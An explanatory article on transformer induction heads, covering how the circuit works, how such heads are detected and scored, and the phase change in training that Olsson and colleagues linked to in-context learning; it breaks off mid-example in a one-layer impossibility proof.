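# Formation of induction heads and the phase change during training

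## What an induction head is and how one is detected

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. If B follows A in a text and A later appears again, the induction head raises the probability the model gives to B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the mechanism in very small models at Anthropic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported that these heads form abruptly, early in training, in models of every size they trained, except those with only one layer. Induction heads have since become a standard case for studying how neural networks acquire abilities, because the mechanism is simple enough to trace part by part and its formation has a large enough effect to show in the training curve of the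 whole model.

### Tokens, loss and two ways of learning

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, to give more probability to the token that actually came next.

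The loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats. The models of Olsson and colleagues had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a uniform guess would give a loss of 11.1 nats. Researchers follow training by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, so the large models' curves are coarser.

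A model can lower its loss through in-weights learning (IWL) or in-context learning (ICL). In IWL, the model stores information in its weights during training. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" often following "Barack", a pairing that a model can learn once and apply to any text. In ICL, the model uses information in the input to predict better, without changing its weights. For example, if a story introduces a character with an invented surname, the model has to use the earlier text to predict that surname later.

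The term in-context learning has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, familiar from work on GPT-3, it means few-shot learning, where a prompt shows several worked examples of a task and the model continues with the next. Olsson and colleagues use the broad sense, in which it means the decrease in loss at later positions in a text. This definition requires no choice of task, but it combines all the ways context can help.

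### Layers, the residual stream and attention

A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum at each position, the residual stream, and later components read from that sum. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the sum into logits. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a component can write to its own subspace. What it writes stays there unless another component removes it.

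An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x$ at each position: a query, a key and a value.

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

It compares the query at the current position $t$ with the keys at all positions $j$ up to $t$, turns the results into attention weights that sum to one, and writes the weighted average of the values back into the stream at $t$:

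$$a_{t,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The queries and keys determine where the head attends, while the values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it does with the attended token. These two operations use different weights, so a head can do one correctly and the other incorrectly.

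### The circuit, step by step

Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley sneezed and Mrs". For simplicity, treat each word as one token. (Real tokenizers split "Dursley" into pieces, and the mechanism then works piece by piece.)

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mrs | Dursley | sneezed | and | Mrs |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | "after Mrs" | "after Dursley" | "after sneezed" | "after and" |

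In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 2 then encodes, in separate subspaces, that its own token is "Dursley" and that the token before it was "Mrs".

In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position 5 from the token there, "Mrs". It computes its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head has filled, so the key at position 2 encodes that the preceding token was "Mrs". The query matches this key, and the head puts most of its attention on position 2. The value at position 2 encodes the token there, "Dursley". The head writes this information into the residual stream at position 5, and the unembedding turns it into a higher logit for "Dursley". If no key matches, the head attends mostly to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

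The previous-token head and the induction head together make up the induction circuit. It depends on composition, one attention head reading what a head in an earlier layer has written. A standard transformer with a single layer has no earlier head to read from and so cannot build the circuit. What the earlier head wrote can enter the later head's queries, keys or values; in the circuit above it enters through the keys. Elhage and colleagues express the match as one matrix. With $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and "prev" and "ind" for the two heads, the score that decides how much position $t$ attends to position $j$ contains the term

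$$W[\text{token}_t,\ \text{token}_{j-1}], \qquad W = W_E^\top \, (W_Q^{\text{ind}})^\top W_K^{\text{ind}} \; W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} \, W_E$$

If $W$ has large entries where the row and column correspond to the same token, the score is high wherever the token before $j$ equals the current token. The token at $j$ does not affect this term, but it alone determines what the head copies.

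This account explains most, but not all, of what induction heads do in small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it on two-layer models without MLPs, in a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Replacing the previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. Replacing the induction head's attention with the plain rule (attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered only about 65%. Also counting matches on two tokens in a row, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10%, which left roughly a quarter unexplained. A correction that Chris Olah later added to the framework paper also suggests that the simple account is incomplete. After the team fixed a software bug, their diagram showed two of the induction heads also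 reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism for the same behaviour, which works through positions and queries. An earlier head attends from the later "Mrs" back to the earlier "Mrs" and copies that token's position, 1, into the residual stream at position 5. The induction head builds its query from this, shifts the position forward by one, and attends to "Dursley" at position 2. Here the composition runs through the query, and it requires a model that writes position information into the residual stream. Many architectures do not, including the ones the Anthropic team trained.

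Predicting that a token will be followed by whatever followed it last time can be wrong. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues compared a model from before induction heads formed with one from after. The later model was much better at finishing the repeated name "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter". They offer the passage only as an illustration, but both changes are what we would expect from copying.

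### Definition by behaviour

One can read the circuit off the weights in a two-layer model, but this is far harder in a large model with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the same two conditions formally in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If positions $i < j$ hold the same token, the head must give comparatively high attention from $j$ to $i+1$, and its update to the residual stream must increase the logit of the token at $i+1$.

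Repeated random tokens distinguish induction heads from simpler copying heads. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in one-layer models copy by attending to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on statistics stored in the weights, and making those tokens more likely. On ordinary English, such a head would often attend to the right word. Random tokens have no plausible successors, so a head can find the right token only by using the repetition. The test is also unlike anything in the training data, so a head that passes it must be applying a rule that does not depend on which tokens A and B are. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), which compares induction heads with models of human recall, uses repeated random tokens partly for this reason.

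Some heads that meet this definition do more than it requires on real text. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found one that also helps to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another matched lines of text by pattern rather than by wording, and put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier lines.

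### The measures

The prefix-matching score turns the attention half of the definition into a number. Take $N$ random tokens, put a start token at position 0, and repeat the sequence once. With $a_{t,j}$ for the head's attention from position $t$ to position $j$,

$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{t,\;t-N+1}$$

The token at position $t$ also appeared at $t-N$, so position $t-N+1$ holds the token that followed it there. This version of the test, with $N = 50$ and an average over 40 sequences, comes from *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026). A head that always put all its attention on position $t-N+1$ would score 1, and one that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01.

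Researchers use different criteria to identify induction heads, and the cutoff varies most. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with some reaching 0.98. The speech recognition study takes the $k$ highest scorers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires a head to exceed the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. Scores form a continuum, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, although a clear group of heads scores well above chance. The number of induction heads found in a model thus depends on the cutoff, and a top-$k$ rule will select $k$ heads even in an untrained network. For tracking formation across checkpoints, the raw score is safer than a count.

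The copying half needs a measure of output. Logit attribution multiplies the head's output at position $t$ directly by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, skipping all later layers, to get its contribution $c$ to every logit. After subtracting the mean $\bar{c}$ and setting negative values to zero, one takes the share that goes to the right token:

$$c = W_U\,\text{output}_t, \qquad \text{LA} = \frac{\max(0,\; c_{\text{target}} - \bar{c})}{\sum_{u \in \text{sequence}} \max(0,\; c_u - \bar{c})}$$

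Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, point out that the copying score doesn't count what a head contributes through later layers. This may apply to the translation head mentioned above, which is in layer 7 of 40 and scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Olsson's team guess that later layers process its output further.

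The simpler score for previous-token heads is the average of $a_{t,t-1}$. In GPT-2 small, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identifies heads 4.11 and 2.2 (layer, then head) as the strongest previous-token heads on random tokens. Two of the model's induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are among its five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores.

All of these describe single heads. Whether the model as a whole can complete the repetition is a separate matter, which Aoyama and colleagues measure by accuracy on the repeated half:

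$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}\{\text{the model's top prediction for position } i \text{ is } x_i\}$$

Here position 1 holds the first random token. Nothing in the text shows that a repeat is about to begin, so the model can only guess the first token of the second copy, and perfect induction reaches 49 out of 50. The same team also records the mean rank of the correct token among all predictions. In their trained models, accuracy rises slightly later than the other measures because it counts only predictions that rank the correct token first. A model that moves the correct token from rank 50,257 to rank 2 still has zero accuracy.

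The in-context learning score leaves random tokens behind and uses ordinary text. If $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$th token of a text,

$$\text{ICL score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A higher in-context learning score means more gain from context. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al.) gives the difference in both orders, so its plots can show improvement as a fall. Its trained models reach about 0.4 nats, so they give the 500th token roughly one and a half times the probability of the 50th, as a geometric average. The paper describes the choice of 50 and 500 as somewhat arbitrary and reports that other positions lead to the same conclusions.

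Because the in-context learning score is a difference, it can rise even when the model gets worse. In the small models studied, removing most heads other than induction heads raised the score. The damaged model predicted worse from stored knowledge, so context could improve its predictions more. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of induction unless the head-level scores rise with it.

### Hard cases

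Some heads attend to the right token but lower its probability. *Interpretability in the Wild* documents heads in GPT-2 small, called "negative name movers", that work against the names they attend to. On repeated random tokens, they lower the logit of the correct next token. If such a head had a high prefix-matching score, it would look exactly like an induction head on an attention plot, but it would not meet the definition because it fails on copying. Many studies nevertheless measure only prefix matching. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* defends this by arguing that high prefix-matching scores single out induction heads, while high copying scores are common among irrelevant heads. Aoyama's team finds that the two scores are highly correlated. Measuring only prefix matching seems reasonable for tracking a population of heads, but a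 claim about a particular head needs both scores.

A head that attends from the later "Mrs" to the earlier "Mrs" misses the target by one position. If it copies, it promotes "Mrs" again instead of "Dursley". It is not an induction head, though it can support one, as in GPT-2's second mechanism, which uses such a head as its first step. Written definitions can easily blur this distinction. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes the prefix-matching score as attention from the second A back to the first A, which taken literally would give a high score to a head that attends to the duplicate. Olsson's team corrected the wording of their own definition in September 2022, six months after publication.

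The third difficulty is that a stored rule can imitate induction. Elhage and colleagues show that heads in one-layer models implement skip-trigrams, rules over three tokens of the form "A … B, so C". For instance, "in" makes "mind" more likely if "keep" appeared earlier. The weights hold the association, and the context only triggers it. Some of these rules come close to copying a sequence. For example, a tokenizer may have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". A head can then learn to attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

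Few-shot prompts make it harder to tell an induction head from a head that imitates one. In the prompt "apple fruit, carrot vegetable, apple", an induction head attends from the last "apple" to "fruit" and raises the probability of "fruit". A head that has stored the skip-trigram "fruit … apple, so fruit" does the same. If the labels are swapped, so that the prompt reads "apple vegetable, carrot fruit, apple", the induction head promotes "vegetable", while the stored rule still promotes "fruit". On repeated random tokens, the stored rule has no pairing to apply and scores near chance. The stored rule mixes in-context and in-weights learning, since the label has to appear in the context before the head can copy it, but the link between apple and fruit is learned in the weights. A falling loss on such a few-shot task does not by itself show which of the two mechanisms has formed.

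## The phase change and the bump in the loss curve

The study of how induction heads form began when Chris Olah of Anthropic noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. He had the idea of checking which individual tokens' losses changed most across the bump, and he connected it to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then tracked 34 transformers, each through one training run, to see how general the bump was and what caused it.

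The study centers on twelve small models with one to six layers and 12 heads per layer. Half have MLPs, and the rest have only attention. The team trained each one on about 10 billion tokens over 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. The text was mostly filtered web pages and internet books, with about 10% Python code. The team also trained a second set of small models on internet books alone, and a few models with an altered attention key that lets a single layer perform induction. Six "full-scale" models, which Anthropic also used in other projects, range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Their checkpoints are from step 32 and each doubling up to step 131,072, with one or two more at the end.

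### The gain from context and the heads

For every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score stays below 0.15 nats early in training, climbs to about 0.4 within a short window, and stays there. At a score of 0.15, the model gives the 500th token only 1.16 times the probability it gives the 50th, compared with about 1.5 times at 0.4. According to the paper's main text, the window falls at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models.

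The jump also appears in a measure that does not depend on choosing positions 50 and 500. For each checkpoint, the team plotted $\partial L / \partial \ln i$, which measures how much the loss $L$ changes for a given percentage increase in the position $i$ in the text. Before the window, the loss largely stops improving at around the 50th token, but afterwards it keeps improving well past that point.

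The prefix-matching scores of individual heads rise in the same window. In the small attention-only models, the new induction heads are in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they are more often in the second-to-last layer, and in the 24- and 40-layer models, most of them are in the first half of the network. The one-layer model forms no induction heads, and its score never rises much.

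Olsson and colleagues call this window the phase change, by analogy with melting ice, but don't claim that it is a phase transition in the strict physical sense. They set its limits using the slope of the in-context learning score, then marked the same interval on their other curves. They therefore show the agreement among the curves on plots, without a test statistic, and it is only as precise as the spacing of the checkpoints allows.

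### The bump

Despite its name, the bump is not a rise in the loss. A loss curve normally falls fast at first and then more and more slowly. If $L(n)$ is the average loss after $n$ tokens of training, the rate of improvement $-dL/dn$ keeps shrinking, which makes the curve convex:

$$\frac{d^2 L}{dn^2} > 0$$

During the phase change, the rate of improvement briefly rises to a local peak before declining again. The loss curve, which had been flattening out, drops more steeply for a while, and the part just before the drop looks like a bulge. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that this is the only place in training where the curve is not convex.

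The bump is small, but it is remarkable that it is visible at all. The loss curve averages over many thousands of tokens of every kind, so a visible bump means that predictions changed on a large share of ordinary text. An ability that affects few tokens leaves no visible trace. Olsson and colleagues give arithmetic as an example. Barez and colleagues make the point more generally, noting that a model may learn many separate skills abruptly, but because each skill matters for a different share of the text, the total loss can still fall smoothly. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that nothing abrupt has happened.

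One-layer models show no bump. The small models' loss curves run close together until the phase change, when the deeper models pull away from the one-layer model. We would expect this if the bump comes from a circuit that needs two attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues had found that one-layer transformers do not follow the scaling laws of deeper ones, the regular relations between a model's size, its training data and its loss. Olsson's team find it plausible that the missing induction heads are the reason. They acknowledge that the comparison is weak evidence on its own, because one-layer and two-layer models could differ in many ways. The altered-key experiment, in which one-layer models do go through the phase change, strengthens it.

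### Losses token by token

The average loss doesn't show which predictions improved, so the team also examined single tokens. They took 10,000 texts, picked one token at random from each, and recorded every checkpoint's loss on those tokens. The losses form a vector of 10,000 numbers for each checkpoint. Two models that make the same predictions have the same vector, even if their weights, size or architecture differ.

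Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, then reduces these vectors to two dimensions. The checkpoints of one training run trace a path in this plane. The path turns abruptly during the phase change for models with more than one layer, but not for the one-layer model. Although two dimensions leave out much of the variation, the turn shows that the model starts to improve on different tokens during the phase change, rather than just learning faster than before.

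In the *Harry Potter* passage, most of the changes in loss between the start and the end of the phase change fall on tokens that occur several times. The loss drops on "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", and rises on the first "Mrs Potter". The rise is better evidence of copying, because almost any improvement in the model could lower the loss on a name. A new error of this kind points to a rule that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

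For systematic evidence the team compared two changes in the loss vector. Let $\ell_{\text{start}}$ and $\ell_{\text{end}}$ be the vectors at the two ends of the phase change. The "before-and-after" vector is their difference, scaled to length one:

$$u = \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}}}{\lVert \ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}} \rVert}$$

The team then removed one attention head $h$ from a checkpoint, measured the new losses $\ell^{(-h)}$, and took the dot product of $u$ with the change:

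$$s_h = u \cdot \left(\ell^{(-h)} - \ell\right)$$

In an invented case with only two tokens, the loss on "leys" falls by 2 nats over the phase change and the loss on "Mrs Potter" rises by 1. Removing a certain head raises the loss on "leys" by 1 and lowers the loss on "Mrs Potter" by 0.5. The two changes point in opposite directions, and $s_h$ is about −1.1. In the small models, $s_h$ is negative for the induction heads, so removing them partly undoes what happened in the phase change. This is much better evidence than the novel, since it covers 10,000 tokens from 10,000 texts.

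When the team removed a head, they kept every later head's attention pattern unchanged. The previous-token head contributes to the circuit mainly by shaping where the induction head attends, and this procedure does not remove that contribution. A small $s_h$ for a previous-token head therefore does not mean that the circuit can do without it.

### Two dates for one event

The paper's main text places the phase change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while its section on model details gives approximately 1 to 3 billion for the small models. The later range may describe the larger models better, but the main text does not limit it to them. The difference matters because two training settings change at around the time of the phase change.

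| Event | Tokens seen (billions) |
|---|---|
| Learning rate reaches its full value (small models) | 1.5 |
| Phase change in the small models, according to the model details | about 1–3 |
| Phase change, according to the main text | about 2.5–5 |
| Cut in weight decay (small models) | about 5 |
| Checkpoints of the full-scale models nearest the window | 1.1, 2.1, then 4.3 or later |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and it often rises gradually from a low value during a warm-up at the start of training. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. According to the main text, the phase change does not appear to correspond to a scheduled change in either. However, on the earlier dating of the phase change, the warm-up ends inside the window, as noted in the model details. On the later dating, weight decay is reduced at the end of the window.

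Other observations from the same study make it unlikely that the schedule is the cause. The cut in weight decay causes a slight deviation in the small models' loss curves, at the same step in every model. The one-layer models had the same warm-up as the others but no phase change. The two-layer model with altered keys went through the phase change earlier than the unaltered version, although the team trained both the same way. A shared schedule cannot explain these differences. It could still affect the timing, since low learning rates slow all learning, and the figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens should not be treated as universal. Aoyama and colleagues have since found that the timing depends on batch size and context size.

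### What the paper left unexplained

The in-context learning score after the phase change is about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues call this one of their stranger observations, since they had expected the gain from context to grow with model size, as most abilities do. To check whether this resulted from how they defined the score, they measured the gain between the last token of the context, the 8,192nd, and various earlier positions. The gains still differed only slightly between models.

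Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain nearly all of their advantage at the very beginning of a text, most of it within the first ten tokens. After that, large and small models reduce their loss by about the same amount. Around the 100th token the small models even improve slightly faster, perhaps because they are picking up information that the large models had already inferred from the opening words. An equal reduction is arguably a greater achievement for the large model, which starts from a lower loss and has only the harder predictions left to improve. The team could not explain why the greater ability of larger models and the greater difficulty of their remaining predictions balance so closely.

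More recent measurements suggest that they do not always balance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models of up to three billion parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens: a conventional one, one that gained layers during training, and one that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. The loss was averaged over positions 40–60 and 490–510 to smooth out irregularities. In all three models the score declined during training, because the predictions of early tokens improved more than those of later ones. The regular checkpoints are too far apart to show induction heads first forming, so the result tells us nothing about the jump itself, but it is evidence against treating a score of 0.4 as a fixed property of transformers.

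The second unexplained finding is that the order of the models by learning speed reverses at the phase change. Olsson and colleagues found this by plotting the derivative of each full-scale model's loss with respect to the logarithm of the tokens seen. Only the reversal is safe to cite, because they describe the order inconsistently. They write that the small models improve more slowly than the large ones before the phase change and faster after it, but in the next paragraph they call it unsurprising that small models learn more quickly early in training.

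A few heads in the small models are also exceptions to the general pattern. The six-layer attention-only model develops a head in the second half of training that is not an induction head, yet removing it has an effect similar to reversing the phase change, so induction heads do not account for every effect of the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head changes the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from the others.

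### From coincidence to cause

Olsson and colleagues observe that induction heads form at the same time as a large rise in in-context learning, in many models of many sizes. They argue that two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide so often by chance, so some connection must exist, and the simplest is that the heads cause the rise. Since over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in the same window, one might naively credit the heads with about that share.

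The 34 models are weaker evidence for the coincidence than their number suggests, because each was trained only once and all models that shared a dataset saw the same texts in the same order. If an unusual stretch of text had triggered the phase change, it would have done so in all of them at once. The best evidence against this is that the phase change developed in the same way in the small models trained only on books. The full-scale models also used an improved version of the main dataset. The study did not retrain the same model from a different random start, which would have shown how much the timing of the phase change varies by chance.

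The timing is also much less exact for the large models. A small model has roughly 40 to 50 checkpoints within a window of 2 to 2.5 billion tokens, while the full-scale models have at most one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion. If the heads and the score both change between one checkpoint and the next, the two changes could be more than a billion tokens apart and still appear simultaneous. The coincidence is therefore strong evidence of some connection in the small models, but only compatible with one in the large models.

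Induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, but they may not cause the improvement. The most serious alternative in the paper is that both have a common cause. The phase change might be when a model first learns to compose its layers, and induction heads would then be one of several products of this ability. Larger models have more heads and so more room for other kinds of composition, which above some size could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. The timing would look the same under either explanation, so observing more models at more checkpoints would not show which is correct.

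Even if the heads cause the rise, the share of 75% holds at most for the moment of the phase change. It also implies a starting score below 0.1 nats, lower than the paper's general bound of 0.15. The loss at the 50th token keeps improving during training, so the model must also keep getting better at predicting the 500th for the difference to stay constant. New mechanisms could therefore come to account for much of the score without changing its value. For this reason, the team considers the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

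Later work confirms that the way models use context keeps changing long after the phase change. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts that define endings for made-up words. One ending means "big", another "small", another "one" and another "many". The prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the missing one. The right answer requires combining the definitions, but a model can instead copy the ending from the most similar example. Early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, a model with public checkpoints, the similar example influences the answer more than the property that the question asks for. The property becomes the stronger influence between 336 and 630 billion tokens, more than 60 times as far into training as the end of the phase change in Olsson's models. The test differs from the in-context learning score, so it doesn't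 show whether that score stayed level over the same period.

Interventions give stronger support for a causal reading. Changing the attention keys shifted the formation of the heads and the rise in the in-context learning score together. Removing induction heads from the small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The same experiment is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head can disturb an MLP that depended on it only loosely, and removing one of two heads that do the same job can have little effect even if that job is important. The team did not run the experiment on the full-scale models, since the compute it needs grows faster than the size of the model. They rate the evidence that induction heads provide the majority of in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only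 models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models. These ratings seem right for the evidence they had in 2022.

### The difference from grokking

Grokking is a delayed form of generalisation that Power and colleagues described in 2022. A network trains repeatedly on a small, closed set of problems, such as sums in modular arithmetic. It soon answers the training problems correctly but still fails on problems it has not seen. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen problems rises sharply. Olsson's team call grokking the closest analogue to the phase change, since both are abrupt changes during a single training run.

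In grokking, the training loss is already low when the change comes and the improvement appears in the test loss, whereas the phase change is visible in the training loss itself. Olsson's models never saw the same training data twice, so every training batch also tested them on new text, and there was no separate stage in which they fitted their training data but failed to generalise. Barez and colleagues note that grokking occurs almost exclusively in closed domains, although general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour. They add that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to the training of large language models.

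By contrast, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, found that models became good at copying from context well after their training loss levelled off. They trained 12-layer models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test input contained 50 different sequences of random tokens, averaging about 18 tokens each, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them. The model had to supply the six tokens that completed it. The loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. The in-context learning score had settled at about 0.5 nats after some 1.85 billion tokens.

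The paper gives three more pieces of evidence for the likeness to grokking. Models with different batch sizes learned to copy after about the same number of updates, 38,000, although they had seen different numbers of tokens by then. Induction heads formed first in shallow layers and later in deeper ones, as circuits do in some studies of grokking. Regularisation, which is known to help grokking, also helped here. With dropout, which randomly switches off connections in training, the surge came at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, and both dropout and weight decay raised the final accuracy.

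These results establish a delay between the jump in the score and reliable copying over long distances. It is more doubtful that the delay is grokking, because the "test set" here is a different task from the training task, whereas in grokking it consists of unseen examples of the same task. Lv and colleagues concede that, because of this difference, the training loss does not capture when copying is complete. Their accuracy measure also exaggerates how sudden the change is, because a completion counts only if the model reproduces all six tokens of the suffix. If a model copied each token independently with a probability of 0.7, it would succeed on about 12% of the tests; with a probability of 0.95, it would succeed on about 74%. A gradual improvement in copying could therefore look sudden. The delay is compatible with simple induction heads forming in an early phase change and copying then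 becoming more reliable over a long period.

### The difference from abilities that appear with scale

Researchers also use the term "phase change" when an ability is absent in small models and present in large ones. Olsson's team use the example of multi-digit arithmetic in GPT-3. This kind of change is plotted against model size, and each point on the curve is a different model at the end of its training. The phase change of induction heads is plotted against the amount of training, and each point is a checkpoint of one model. An ability that appears with scale can surprise developers when they build a larger model, while the formation of induction heads can make a checkpoint at 2 billion tokens a poor guide to the same model at 5 billion.

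Induction heads do not require a large model, and they formed in models with two layers as well as in models with 40. The only size threshold is between one layer and two, because induction heads normally require composition between attention heads in different layers. A one-layer model can also form them if its keys are altered.

The two phenomena also differ in how well they withstand a well-known objection. Barez and colleagues recount the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that many abilities seem to emerge abruptly with scale only because researchers score them as all-or-nothing. Accuracy on exact answers can jump while the probability of the right answer improves smoothly. Barez and colleagues conclude that this explains some reported cases but not all. The objection has little force against the phase change in Olsson's models, because the loss, the in-context learning score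 and the prefix-matching score are continuous, and all three change quickly within the same window.

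## What the architecture must allow

Standard transformers need at least two layers to form induction heads, because an attention score in the first layer depends on too little of the text.

### What a single layer cannot compare

In the first layer, no earlier head has moved information between positions. The query at position $t$ therefore depends only on the token at $t$, and the key at position $j$ only on the token at $j$, perhaps along with their positions. Induction needs the attention score to depend also on the token before $j$.

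Two short texts show the problem:

- "Mrs Dursley met Mr Potter and Mrs"
- "Mr Dursley met Mrs Potter and Mrs"

Induction should continue the first text with "Dursley" and the second with "Potter". But "Dursley" is at position 2 in both texts, "Potter" is at position 5 in both, and the final token is the same. A first-layer head therefore gives each name the same score in both texts, so if it scores one name higher than the other, it is wrong in one of the texts. The head can also attend to the earlier "Mrs", but there it can read only "Mrs" and perhaps the position, not the name that followed. In a two-layer model, the previous-token head marks "Dursley" as coming after "Mrs" in the first text and marks "Potter" that way in the second, and the next layer can read the mark.

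### Altered keys

If the missing token is the whole obstacle, adding it to the keys should let a single layer perform induction. Olsson and colleagues tested this with an architecture they call "smeared keys". Each head $h$ gets one extra trainable number $\alpha^h$, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The head then mixes each key with the key of the position before:

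$$k^h_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\, k^h_{j-1}$$

The first token keeps its ordinary key. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is near 0, the key at "Dursley" is almost entirely the key of the preceding "Mrs". The query from the later "Mrs" matches this key, and because the values have not changed, the head copies "Dursley". At $\sigma(\alpha^h) = 0.5$ the earlier "Mrs" and "Dursley" would match the query equally well, so the head still has to learn a low $\alpha^h$.

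With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and models with two or more layers showed it earlier than usual. Making a model larger, by contrast, does not change when its induction heads form. The models with and without smeared keys trained on the same data, so at least part of the usual delay before the phase change seems to be the time needed to form a working pair of heads.

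The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence that induction heads cause the gain from context. Smeared keys help any head that uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, so they may cause other abilities besides induction to form earlier. The effect was also smaller in larger models, and Olsson's team rate the evidence for those models as weak. They conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context.

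Other ways of mixing in the previous token also work. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) tested one-layer models on a synthetic task in which the input lists pairs of tokens and the model must supply the partner of a given token. A standard attention layer reached 2% accuracy. Adding a short convolution, which blends neighbouring positions, in front of the queries, keys and values raised accuracy to 99%, and adding it to the keys alone or the values alone worked as well.

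*Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026) adds to each query and key a multiple of its difference from the previous token's, and raises a single layer from 1.2% to 83.4% on a similar task. Maitra's explanation is less convincing. It stresses the term that compares the token before $t$ with the token before $j$, but on a repeated sequence that term points one place short of the target. The expanded score also contains the comparison that induction needs, between the token at $t$ and the token before $j$, with a negative sign that the learned weights can reverse.

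### The price of staying with one layer

A standard single layer does have one way out. It could copy the entire text, with positions, into the last position and leave it to an MLP to look up the answer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that any one-layer solution has to pay roughly this price. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. If a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, width $m$ and $p$ bits of precision does this correctly for every text of length $n$, then

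$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof treats the transformer as two people communicating. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then give the value of bit $i^*$ in her list. Since she doesn't know which bit he needs, her message must contain at least $k$ bits of information.

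Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob needs the second. Together they write the sequence

0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

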